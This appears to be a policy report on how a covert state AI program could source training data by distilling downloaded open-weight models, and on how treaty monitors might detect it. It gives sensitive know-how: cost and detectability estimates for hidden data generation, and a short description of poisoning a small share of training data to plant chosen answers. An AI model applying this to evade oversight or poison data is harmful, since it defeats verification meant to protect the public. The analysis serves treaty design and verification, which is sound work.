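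The team chose passages with a lot of reasoning from web pages, books and code, and had a language model turn them into exercises, discussions and worked problems. A model then criticized and revised the drafts. For code, the team also had a model read existing pieces and write the instruction that would have produced each one. The team kept each pair only if code regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original.

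The team also collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. It discarded questions on which every answer agreed, because they were too easy, and questions on which the answers were entirely inconsistent, because they were too hard or ambiguous. For the rest, it treated the most common answer as correct.

Abdin and colleagues argue that model-written text is easier to learn from than human text. A person may solve a mathematics problem on scrap paper and then write the answer first, so a model trained on that page has to predict the answer before it sees any working. A language model writes each token using only the ones before it, so its steps come in an order that another model can follow.

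| Source of Phi-4's pretraining text | Share of training | Unique tokens | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Phi-4 was pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats. At least 55 percent of them were synthetic text or rewrites, although these made up only 580 billion of the 3.3 trillion unique tokens. The paper elsewhere gives 400 billion, perhaps because that figure leaves out some of the rewrites. In a smaller experiment, models trained on 12 passes over the same synthetic text scored higher on MMLU than models trained on four passes, with new web pages for the rest of their training. At least for small models, a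 few hundred billion good synthetic tokens can therefore be repeated to supply much of the pretraining data.

Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on two of the 13 tests in the paper. It scored 56.1 percent on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, against GPT-4o's 50.6, and 80.4 percent on the mathematics test MATH, against 74.6. Memorization probably doesn't explain the mathematics result, because Phi-4 also outscored much larger models on competition exams held in November 2024, after Microsoft had finished collecting its training data.

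GPT-4o beat Phi-4 on the other 11 tests. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, GPT-4o scored 39.4 percent and Phi-4 scored 3.0. Small models generally know fewer facts, but size explains only part of the gap. The Phi-4 team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and compared it with Phi-3, an earlier model of about the same size trained partly on web pages. The synthetic-only model did 12.1 points better on a programming test and 14.8 points worse on a trivia test. Replacing half of its training text with rewritten web pages cut the trivia deficit to 7.7 points. The team therefore kept some real web text in the final mix even though it did little for reasoning.

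Real text also mattered as source material. Questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones, and small errors in a source passage could badly damage the documents a model generated from it.

### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, used open-weight teachers for a much larger model, Inkling, which it released on July 15, 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. News reports agreed that the company had used data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, but disagreed about when. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) said the company used the data in the final training phase. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* said it used the data in pretraining, but then described post-training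 datasets.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the company pretrained its model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". This step used a small fraction of the compute. Most of the post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks written by people and models.

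Thinking Machines Lab hasn't published how many examples Kimi wrote for Inkling or what they covered. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists synthetic data as one source among several, without amounts. The Indian Express reports that the company will use only its own post-training data for its next model. Inkling was the company's first major training effort, so Kimi probably filled a gap that a developer with an earlier model of its own would not have. A secret program in a country with established AI companies might not need a foreign model as a teacher for this purpose.

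### What a trillion tokens would cost

Kimi K2.5 has 32.86 billion active parameters, according to NVIDIA. Generating one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 6.6 × 10¹⁰, so a trillion tokens take 6.6 × 10²² operations. An H100 running at its full speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 18,000 hours to generate them.

Chips run far below full speed when they generate text, because they spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory. Assuming they reach 1 to 5 percent of full speed, each chip generates roughly 150 to 760 tokens per second, and the job takes between 365,000 and 1.8 million chip-hours. If the program assigned 10,000 of its 500,000 H100-equivalents to the job, or 2 percent, it would take between a day and a half and eight days.

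All the hidden chips together supply 1.2 billion chip-hours in 100 days, so generating a trillion tokens would use between 0.03 and 0.15 percent of that time. At $2 an hour, that would cost between $0.7 million and $3.7 million. A trillion tokens is two and a half times Phi-4's 400 billion synthetic tokens, and more than the highest estimate of what five Chinese companies took from Claude in mid-2026.

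Careful methods take more compute because the developer throws away some of the drafts. If the program kept one token in ten, generating a trillion usable tokens would take 0.3 to 1.5 percent of the 100 days. Replacing the whole 66-trillion-token corpus that the 2022 scaling rule suggests would take 2 to 10 percent if the program kept every token, and 20 to 100 percent if it kept one in ten. A program short of research compute could easily generate synthetic data as a supplement, but it would not have enough compute to write its whole corpus to a high standard.

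Generating text also doesn't require a large cluster. Thinking Machines Lab says that Inkling, which is about as big as Kimi K2.5, runs on 16 Nvidia H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), or on eight if the model is compressed. Each group of chips can generate text independently, whereas a pretraining run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. A rule that applied only to large clusters would therefore not cover text generation.

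### Model collapse

Repeatedly training on model-written text can damage a model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this effect model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) and demonstrated it with OPT-125m, a Meta language model with only 125 million parameters.

They first fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. Then they gave it 64 tokens at a time from the same articles and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned a second model on this dataset, used that model to write a third dataset, and so on, testing each generation on real text.

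The study measured the damage with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text instead of real text raised it by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

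This happens because any generated dataset is a finite sample. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model that has learned the distribution perfectly writes a million documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If the fact is missing, the next model trained on those documents can't learn it or pass it on. Rare material disappears first, and each generation loses more. A real model also makes errors, and its successors learn those too.

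This was a harsh test, because the model was tiny and nobody filtered its output. The researchers also generated text by searching for the most probable continuation, which favors common phrasing. In a second version, they mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into each generation's training data and saw only minor degradation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't throw away their old data when they add new data. When the researchers added each generation's synthetic text to the real data, the error stayed bounded instead of continuing to grow.

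Later work still disagrees about collapse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) states that collapse persists as models get larger and that even a very small share of synthetic text can trigger it. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners trained on generated data can settle on a stable, structured dataset. That result covers only simplified networks, and the researchers say they would need to extend it to realistic ones. Some of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "collapse". It could mean that each model is worse than the last, or that a trillion synthetic tokens improve a model less than a trillion real ones would, and the second can be true when the first is false.

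A secret program should be able to avoid the severe form by including its stored human-written text in every run. Even if it trained a new generation every year for a decade, no generation would have to learn only from the previous one. The milder loss is harder to avoid, as Phi-4's trivia scores suggest, though giving the model documents to consult would make up for part of it.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

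A student model that only imitates its teacher also copies the teacher's mistakes. Phi-4 still beat its teacher, GPT-4o, at mathematics and science, partly because its developers selected which of GPT-4o's answers to train it on.

Voting among several answers improves on the teacher only where the teacher is usually right. If each answer has a 60 percent chance of being correct and all the wrong answers agree, the majority of nine answers is correct 73 percent of the time. At 40 percent, the majority is correct only 27 percent of the time, so voting makes the data worse. An automatic checker can still help there, because it can pick out one correct answer among many wrong ones.

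Abdin and colleagues also looked for individual tokens that strongly affect whether a solution succeeds. In one of GPT-4o's attempts at a mathematics problem, the chance of reaching the right answer was 31 percent at the start, and a few tokens each moved it by 20 percentage points or more. The team found such tokens by restarting solutions many times from different points and checking the results, which again requires knowing the right answer. They turned these tokens into about 250,000 training pairs, each of which taught Phi-4 to prefer the better token at that point.

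Thinking Machines Lab's models show how much a student can gain from training that doesn't come from its teacher. After Inkling, the company released Inkling-Small, which has 12 billion active parameters. According to iXBT's *Thinking Machines Lab выпустила открытую Inkling-Small* (2026), the company trained it by on-policy distillation from Inkling, then by two weeks of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probability the teacher assigns to each token. This works best with the teacher's full probabilities, which a developer can get from an open-weight model but rarely from a commercial service.

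| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | Inkling-Small | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 29.4% | 29.7% | 31.6% | 53.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a command line) | 51.3% | 63.8% | 64.7% | 84.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 36.9% | 43.9% | 20.9% (preview version) | 68.3% |

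These are the developer's figures, and some of the scores for other companies' models are self-reported. Inkling outscored Kimi K2.5 on every test in the table, but it had its own pretraining and extensive reinforcement learning, so little of its lead comes from Kimi. Inkling-Small relied much more on its teacher. It beat Inkling on the reasoning and programming tests but had less than half Inkling's score on factual questions, at least in the preview version. Reinforcement learning can improve a skill that a program can check, but it adds few facts that were missing from the student's training text.

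Both models remained far behind the best closed model of the time. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling's reasoning scores rose log-linearly during reinforcement learning, so each doubling of the number of attempts brought roughly the same gain. Going from 30 million to 60 million attempts would therefore add about as much as going from 15 million to 30 million, but take twice the compute. A downloaded teacher would let a secret program start near the teacher's level, but each further gain of the same size would take more compute than the last.

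### How far open models trail closed ones

The quality of this substitute depends on the best model anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the strongest open-weight models had trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025, when the institute measured three months (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

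Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model. The LessWrong forum post *how far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. It adds that people testing open models sometimes run them through services that degrade their answers, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, puts the range on Epoch's index at three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1. It warns that the index runs models in simple setups instead of the coding tools that developers train them to use.

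For AI research, the gap between open-weight and closed models may be small on some tasks and large on others. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares models on 69 problems in kernel optimization, which means speeding up the low-level programs that do a computer's heavy calculations. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 on average in ten hours, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 solved about 56. On short, well-defined engineering work like this, an open-weight teacher would be nearly as good as a closed one. The test gives little evidence about how well models choose which experiments to run.

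The lag stays at a few months only because developers keep releasing new models. If an agreement ended releases but let closed models improve, then five years later the best downloadable model would be more than five years behind. A secret program could use it to bootstrap a first model, as Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi, but would need another way to keep up with lawful frontier models.

Under a complete freeze, the last open model would stay four to eight months behind the frozen frontier while the agreement held. Any state with a copy would then start close to the limit, and the main uncertainty would be how far its own reinforcement learning could take it past that limit. The AI Futures Project's scenario falls between these cases, because the governments raise the limit slowly and companies everywhere reach it. A secret program would always have a lawful teacher at the limit if those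 companies published their parameters, but it would have to go back to harvesting, and risk exposure, if they only sold access.

No agreement could recall the models that companies have already released. Inkling's parameters take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so a single hard drive can hold several models of that size. Monitors would have to assume that every interested state had kept copies of the best released models.

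The lag might also lengthen without an agreement. American agencies accuse the makers of several leading open models of training on outputs harvested from American models, and if the new defenses against harvesting work, later open models may improve more slowly. Developers are also becoming more cautious about releases. Thinking Machines Lab launched Inkling 2 Small on November 5, 2026, without its parameters, and planned to publish them a week later, after outside safety tests. A week matters little to a secret program, but if a government required months of testing, the lag would grow by that much.

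If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, states without their own AI companies would suffer most, because other states could obtain a closed domestic model to use as the teacher.

### What monitors could see

Downloading an open-weight model reveals as little as copying a public web corpus, because people worldwide copy the same files. For example, The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that Cursor built its coding model on Kimi K2.5. A monitor who saw a Chinese or American laboratory download Kimi would learn nothing about the laboratory's plans.

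After downloading the teacher model, the program has no further contact with its developer, so it doesn't create the account and request records that exposed the harvesting campaigns. The remaining evidence would be the chips, the electricity they use, and the staff who run them.

The student model itself might carry evidence of its teacher. It can pick up the teacher's favorite phrases, typical mistakes or habit of refusing certain subjects, and it sometimes gives the teacher's name when a user asks what it is. A student may also partly learn a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's choice of words. But companies usually apply watermarks on their own servers as they generate text, so a downloaded model's output would often lack one.

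Later training can also remove these traces. A Chinese teacher might leave a model reluctant to discuss subjects that China censors. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling to answer questions on such subjects directly, and it reports that tests by the software company Cognition found the model strongly resistant to censorship. Reinforcement learning also made Inkling's reasoning shorter and less grammatical, although the reward did not target either change. An examiner relying on style or on censored subjects might therefore have missed Kimi's contribution, which outsiders know about because the lab disclosed it.

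All of these tests require access to the student, and a secret program would not offer its model to the public. If inspectors obtained a copy, evidence that it had learned from Kimi would only link it to a teacher that lawful developers also use. Evidence that it had learned from a closed model would be more useful, because that model's owner could search its records for whoever had collected the text. This evidence might still mislead, since a student can also pick up a closed model's writing from ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek's base model may have done.

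## Proposals to monitor training data under an agreement

Copying a corpus, downloading a teacher model and generating text on hidden chips leave almost no evidence for monitors to find. Several researchers have proposed rules that would create evidence or restrict the data itself, though most designed them for lawful companies. The 2024 paper *Data-Centric AI Governance* makes the general case for regulating data. It disputes that the largest models drive the risk and argues that data is a more durable basis for regulation than model size.

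### Five mechanisms in the data supply chain

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) make the main proposal in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. They review 15 mechanisms and recommend five that they consider underexplored. The last two columns of the table give an assessment of whom each mechanism would catch.

| Mechanism | How it works | Domestic company | Hostile state's secret program |
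|---|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Data producers plant unique markers in their data and test whether a model knows them | Yes, if testers can question its model | No, unless monitors obtain the model |
| Mandatory filtering | Developers run automatic filters that remove dangerous material before training | Only with an audit | No |
| Mandatory reporting | Above a threshold, developers and vendors disclose their datasets to an outside evaluator | Yes, if the evaluator can check the report | No |
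| Data security | Developers and vendors protect datasets and the algorithms that generate synthetic data | Not designed to | May block or expose a theft |
| Customer checks | Vendors verify who is requesting certain datasets and tell the government | Yes | Only if it buys abroad |

A canary string works because it is too random to guess. Suppose a laboratory puts a string of 32 random hexadecimal digits in every file of a dangerous dataset, and a tester gives a model the first 24 digits and asks for the other eight. A model that hadn't trained on the string would have about a one in 4.3 billion (16⁸) chance of getting them right. A correct answer is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that the model trained on the string, although the string may have come from a web page that quoted the file. A wrong answer proves little, because models don't memorize everything they train on.

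Filtering training data changes what a model learns, but someone still has to check that the developer did it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses data audits for this purpose but argues that standard-setting bodies may lack the expertise, or the access to training data, to write detailed rules. A filter for dangerous biology would also leave in text about AI research, which is probably what a secret program would want most.

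*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) says developers could disclose a list of their training datasets, among other things, and suggests that they begin voluntarily. A secret program would not file a report, so monitors would learn from the reports only what lawful developers are doing.

The value of customer checks depends on which government receives the results. If another country's secret program bought training tasks from an American vendor, the American government would learn the buyer's name, but if the program bought them from a vendor in its own country, that vendor would report to the government running the program.

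Hausenloy and colleagues concede that data is difficult to control because it is easy to copy and hide. They still think scarcity gives governments some leverage, because developers need more good text as they scale up. They say the data needed grows roughly linearly with compute, but under the 2022 scaling rule they cite, it grows with the square root of compute. Ten times the compute therefore calls for only about 3.2 times the text.

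They also reason that a model regulated to lack an ability could not write data that teaches that ability, so the danger comes from unregulated models. R1-Zero is a counterexample, since it became much better at mathematics by learning from its own attempts, which an automatic checker scored. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data may undermine both data governance and compute governance.

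### A public data trust

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public trust to hold training data. The trust would scrape the web, take in user data from technology platforms (by government order if necessary), and collect the work of crowdworkers through labeling platforms. Commercial developers would license the data for a share of their revenue, and the money would support the artists, writers and others whose work the models learn from. The proposal aims to give the public bargaining power over AI companies and doesn't address treaties.

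The half of the plan that concerns web text would not work because copies of that text are already public. Chan and colleagues suggest that the trust could start from Common Crawl, but anyone who wanted to avoid the trust could use Common Crawl too. They consider a ban infeasible, partly because researchers and archivists depend on scraping. The trust could therefore control only new text, which adds little each year to the copies people already have.

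Access to crowdworkers' labels is easier to control, because nobody can have copied a judgement that hasn't been made yet. But the data trust's control over labels weakens as models learn to make these judgements, and Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 that the trust could lose its bargaining power because of model-written data.

If a state ran a secret program, the trust would become a supplier of its training data. Chan and colleagues foresee a government pressing the trust to release data for a national model to serve its intelligence services, despite the trust's privacy objections. They recommend independence like a central bank's, which would be little protection against a government already prepared to break a treaty. The trust would also have gathered user data that officials would otherwise have to demand from each company. But its access records would all be in one place, and an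 agreement could give inspectors the right to read them.

### What draft agreements require

Drafts of international agreements concentrate on compute, as in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The most detailed provisions on data come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants states to halt work towards superintelligence. The first version of its draft agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The later version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

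Both proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to report runs above 10²² before they start. Under the first, the report would include all the training code, and inspectors would get supervised access to the data. Scher and colleagues would also require the report to include all the training data. Their inspectors could review it on site, with a log of who saw what, but could not take storage devices away. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve each run in writing, and the authority could refuse a run if it did not get enough access to the data.

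A run at the ceiling would use about 1.8 trillion tokens under the 2022 scaling rule and about 11 trillion at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters. That is 7 to 42 terabytes of text, so inspectors would have to read samples and search the rest with software. They might find answers better than any declared model could have written, which would be evidence of an undeclared one. But a state with a secret program would have strong reason to keep its data out of declared runs. The program could do an unreported run at the ceiling in under two hours on its own 500,000 H100-equivalents, operating at 30 percent of full speed.

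Both versions also restrict research on the methods used to create frontier models, which they define to include data curation and data generation. The authority could therefore ban improvements to web filters like FineWeb's or task generators like SWE-smith, and a ban would also cover publishing them. Scher and colleagues want research limits because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. After three years, a fixed compute limit would allow capabilities that once needed 27 times as much compute. A publication ban would also cut a secret program off from new public datasets and recipes. *AI 2040* would instead make all AI research public, so a secret program could keep learning from it.

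Whistleblower protections may matter more for monitoring data than any of the rules on datasets. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, voids non-disclosure agreements that would silence them, and requires states to offer them asylum. These protections would cover annotators and data vendors' staff. But an unusual order for data is not itself a violation, so these workers would need some reason to connect it to forbidden training.

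The first version has no clause on distillation or open-weight releases. Scher and colleagues don't mention distillation in their definitions or training rules, but they do cover models released before the agreement. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ ceiling by mid-2025, and many of these are open-weight. They consider it infeasible to stop people using them, so they would cap any further training of existing models at 10²³ operations. Distillation into an existing model would count towards that cap. The table compares three cases with the rules, counting six operations per active parameter per token.

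| Further training | Operations | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on R1's 804,745 supervised examples | 1.3 × 10²¹ | No report |
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | about 10²² | Close to the reporting level |
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all the text that Anthropic's September 2026 report describes | 2.8 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²³ | Report, or a ban at the top of the range |

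The figure for R1-Zero is based on an assumed average of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for each of its 5.3 million attempts, and it includes two operations per active parameter for generating each token. On these estimates, the cap would allow ten times the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, and distillation on the scale that DeepSeek used would not need to be reported. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as guesses that need further study. Lower thresholds would cover distillation but would also require far more small developers to file reports.

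### Proving what a model was trained on

A developer could show inspectors one dataset and train on another. Chan and colleagues describe three checks for this problem, because their trust had to verify that licensees used only its data.

The trust would check whether a developer used its data by secretly altering a little of it, so that a model trained on it gives a chosen answer to a chosen question. Earlier research had shown that changing 0.01 percent of a set of captioned images can make a model give any caption the attacker wants for a particular picture. The trust would then question the finished model. The chosen answers would show that the developer used the altered data, but not whether it also used other data.

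One proposed way to check which data a model was trained on is proof of learning. The developer saves the model's parameters at intervals during training and lists the data used in each interval. A verifier first checks that the starting parameters are random, so that no earlier training is hidden in them. The verifier then picks some intervals, repeats the training on the listed data, and checks that the result matches the next saved parameters within a small tolerance.

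Repeating the whole run would double the compute used, so the verifier repeats only a random sample of intervals. If a fraction *f* of the intervals involved undeclared data, and repeating such an interval always exposes it, *k* random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. When *f* is 1 percent, 100 checks succeed 63 percent of the time and 300 succeed 95 percent of the time. With 10,000 intervals, 300 checks would repeat 3 percent of the training. The assumption that repetition always exposes undeclared data may fail, because a developer might forge records that pass. In 2023 no method of choosing intervals had a formal guarantee against this.

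The last step is to check that the model in use is the one the verifier examined. A company that rents out computing power could compare digital fingerprints of each model's parameters, or the trust could compare the probabilities that the two models give on unusual inputs. Chan and colleagues admit that the trust can do little if only the developer has the final parameters.

All three checks require answers from the model, copies of it saved during training, or its final parameters. Training data affects a model only by changing its parameters, so monitors who can see neither the parameters nor their effects have nothing to test. A secret program would give them none of this access. If monitors obtained its model some other way, the model's abilities might already prove the violation, and its training data would mainly help them identify the program's suppliers.

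Recent proposals still rely on people at the site. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lists rerunning declared workloads at the agency's own facility as one possible method, which is the same idea as proof of learning. Scher and colleagues describe remote technical checks as being at an early stage and expect inspectors to need physical access to chips at first. Outsiders without the developer's records have a harder task. As evidence of the limits of examining models alone, Hausenloy and colleagues cite research on membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's responses whether it trained on a given text. Similarly, open parameters and a detailed paper have not settled the dispute over DeepSeek-R1's training data, which began as soon as the model came out in January 2025.

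### What a weak data signal adds

If monitors can't prove what a hidden model was trained on, they may still notice signs that someone is gathering data. Some signs already appear in website logs, leaks from vendors and AI companies' account records. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a secret program that spreads its chips over tens of thousands of small sites. It predicts that chip tracing, whistleblowing technicians and challenge inspections (visits to a suspected site at short notice) would make the program highly unlikely to stay secret, but it gives no probabilities and doesn't discuss signs of data gathering.

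Bayes' rule shows how much such a signal should change a monitor's estimate. The odds that a program exists after the signal equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the signal if there is a program and divided by its probability if there isn't. All the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Monitors initially put the chance that a country has a secret program at 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. They then find unexplained power use at an industrial site, which they would expect 50 percent of the time if there were a program and 5 percent of the time if there weren't. The finding is 10 times as likely with a program as without one, so the odds rise to 10 to 49, a probability of 17 percent.

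Next, a foreign vendor reports that an unidentified customer in that country has ordered a large set of AI research tasks. In a given year, a secret program would have a 30 percent chance of placing a noticeable order like this, and each lawful company would have a 5 percent chance. With *n* lawful companies, the probability that monitors see at least one such order is 1 − 0.95ⁿ without a secret program and 1 − 0.7 × 0.95ⁿ with one.

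| Lawful companies that could have placed the order | Chance of an order without a program | Chance with a program | Ratio | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 34% | 6.7 | 58% |
| 8 | 34% | 54% | 1.6 | 25% |
| 30 | 79% | 85% | 1.1 | 18% |

The same order more than triples the suspicion in a country with one AI company but barely changes it in a country with 30. If no order appears, suspicion falls to 12.5 percent regardless of the number of companies.

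Customer checks and dataset reports therefore have a use that the table of mechanisms leaves out. They would let monitors rule out lawful buyers, which moves a country from the bottom row towards the top, though they would not make the secret program identify itself. Monitors would also rule out some of the program's own orders if a lawful company placed them on its behalf. If that halved the chance of a noticeable order from 30 to 15 percent, suspicion in the top row would reach 44 percent instead of 58.

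The same reasoning applies when an AI company traces a harvesting campaign to a state body. If a secret program would be caught harvesting 10 percent of the time, and other state bodies in the country would be caught 2 percent of the time, the discovery raises the estimated probability of a secret program from 17 to 55 percent. If other state bodies would be caught 20 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 22 percent. Wrong attributions push the result towards 22 percent, as does mistaking state institutions' ordinary use of foreign models for harvesting. Anthropic found that this ordinary use was mostly for civilian science.

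An insider's report is rarer but much stronger evidence. For example, an annotator might report that she has been grading research plans better than any lawful model can write. If monitors would receive such a report 2 percent of the time when there is a secret program and 0.02 percent of the time when there isn't, the likelihood ratio is about 100, and the report raises their estimated probability of a program from 17 to 95 percent. The report is such strong evidence because ordinary companies give people almost no reason to make one, although they order training tasks every week.

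Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent, and here they may not be. A lawful company opening a new data center would use more power and also order more data. If that is the most likely innocent explanation for the power use, monitors should expect a data order even from a lawful company, so seeing one should raise their suspicion very little.

Monitors also have to decide how much suspicion justifies each action. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country and requires the country to admit inspectors within 24 hours. At 25 percent suspicion, the site with the unexplained power use might justify one of these inspections. The draft also authorizes sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, but a vendor's report about an unknown customer would be a very poor basis for either. An inspection can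 settle the matter without force, because undeclared chips in the building would be direct evidence of a violation.
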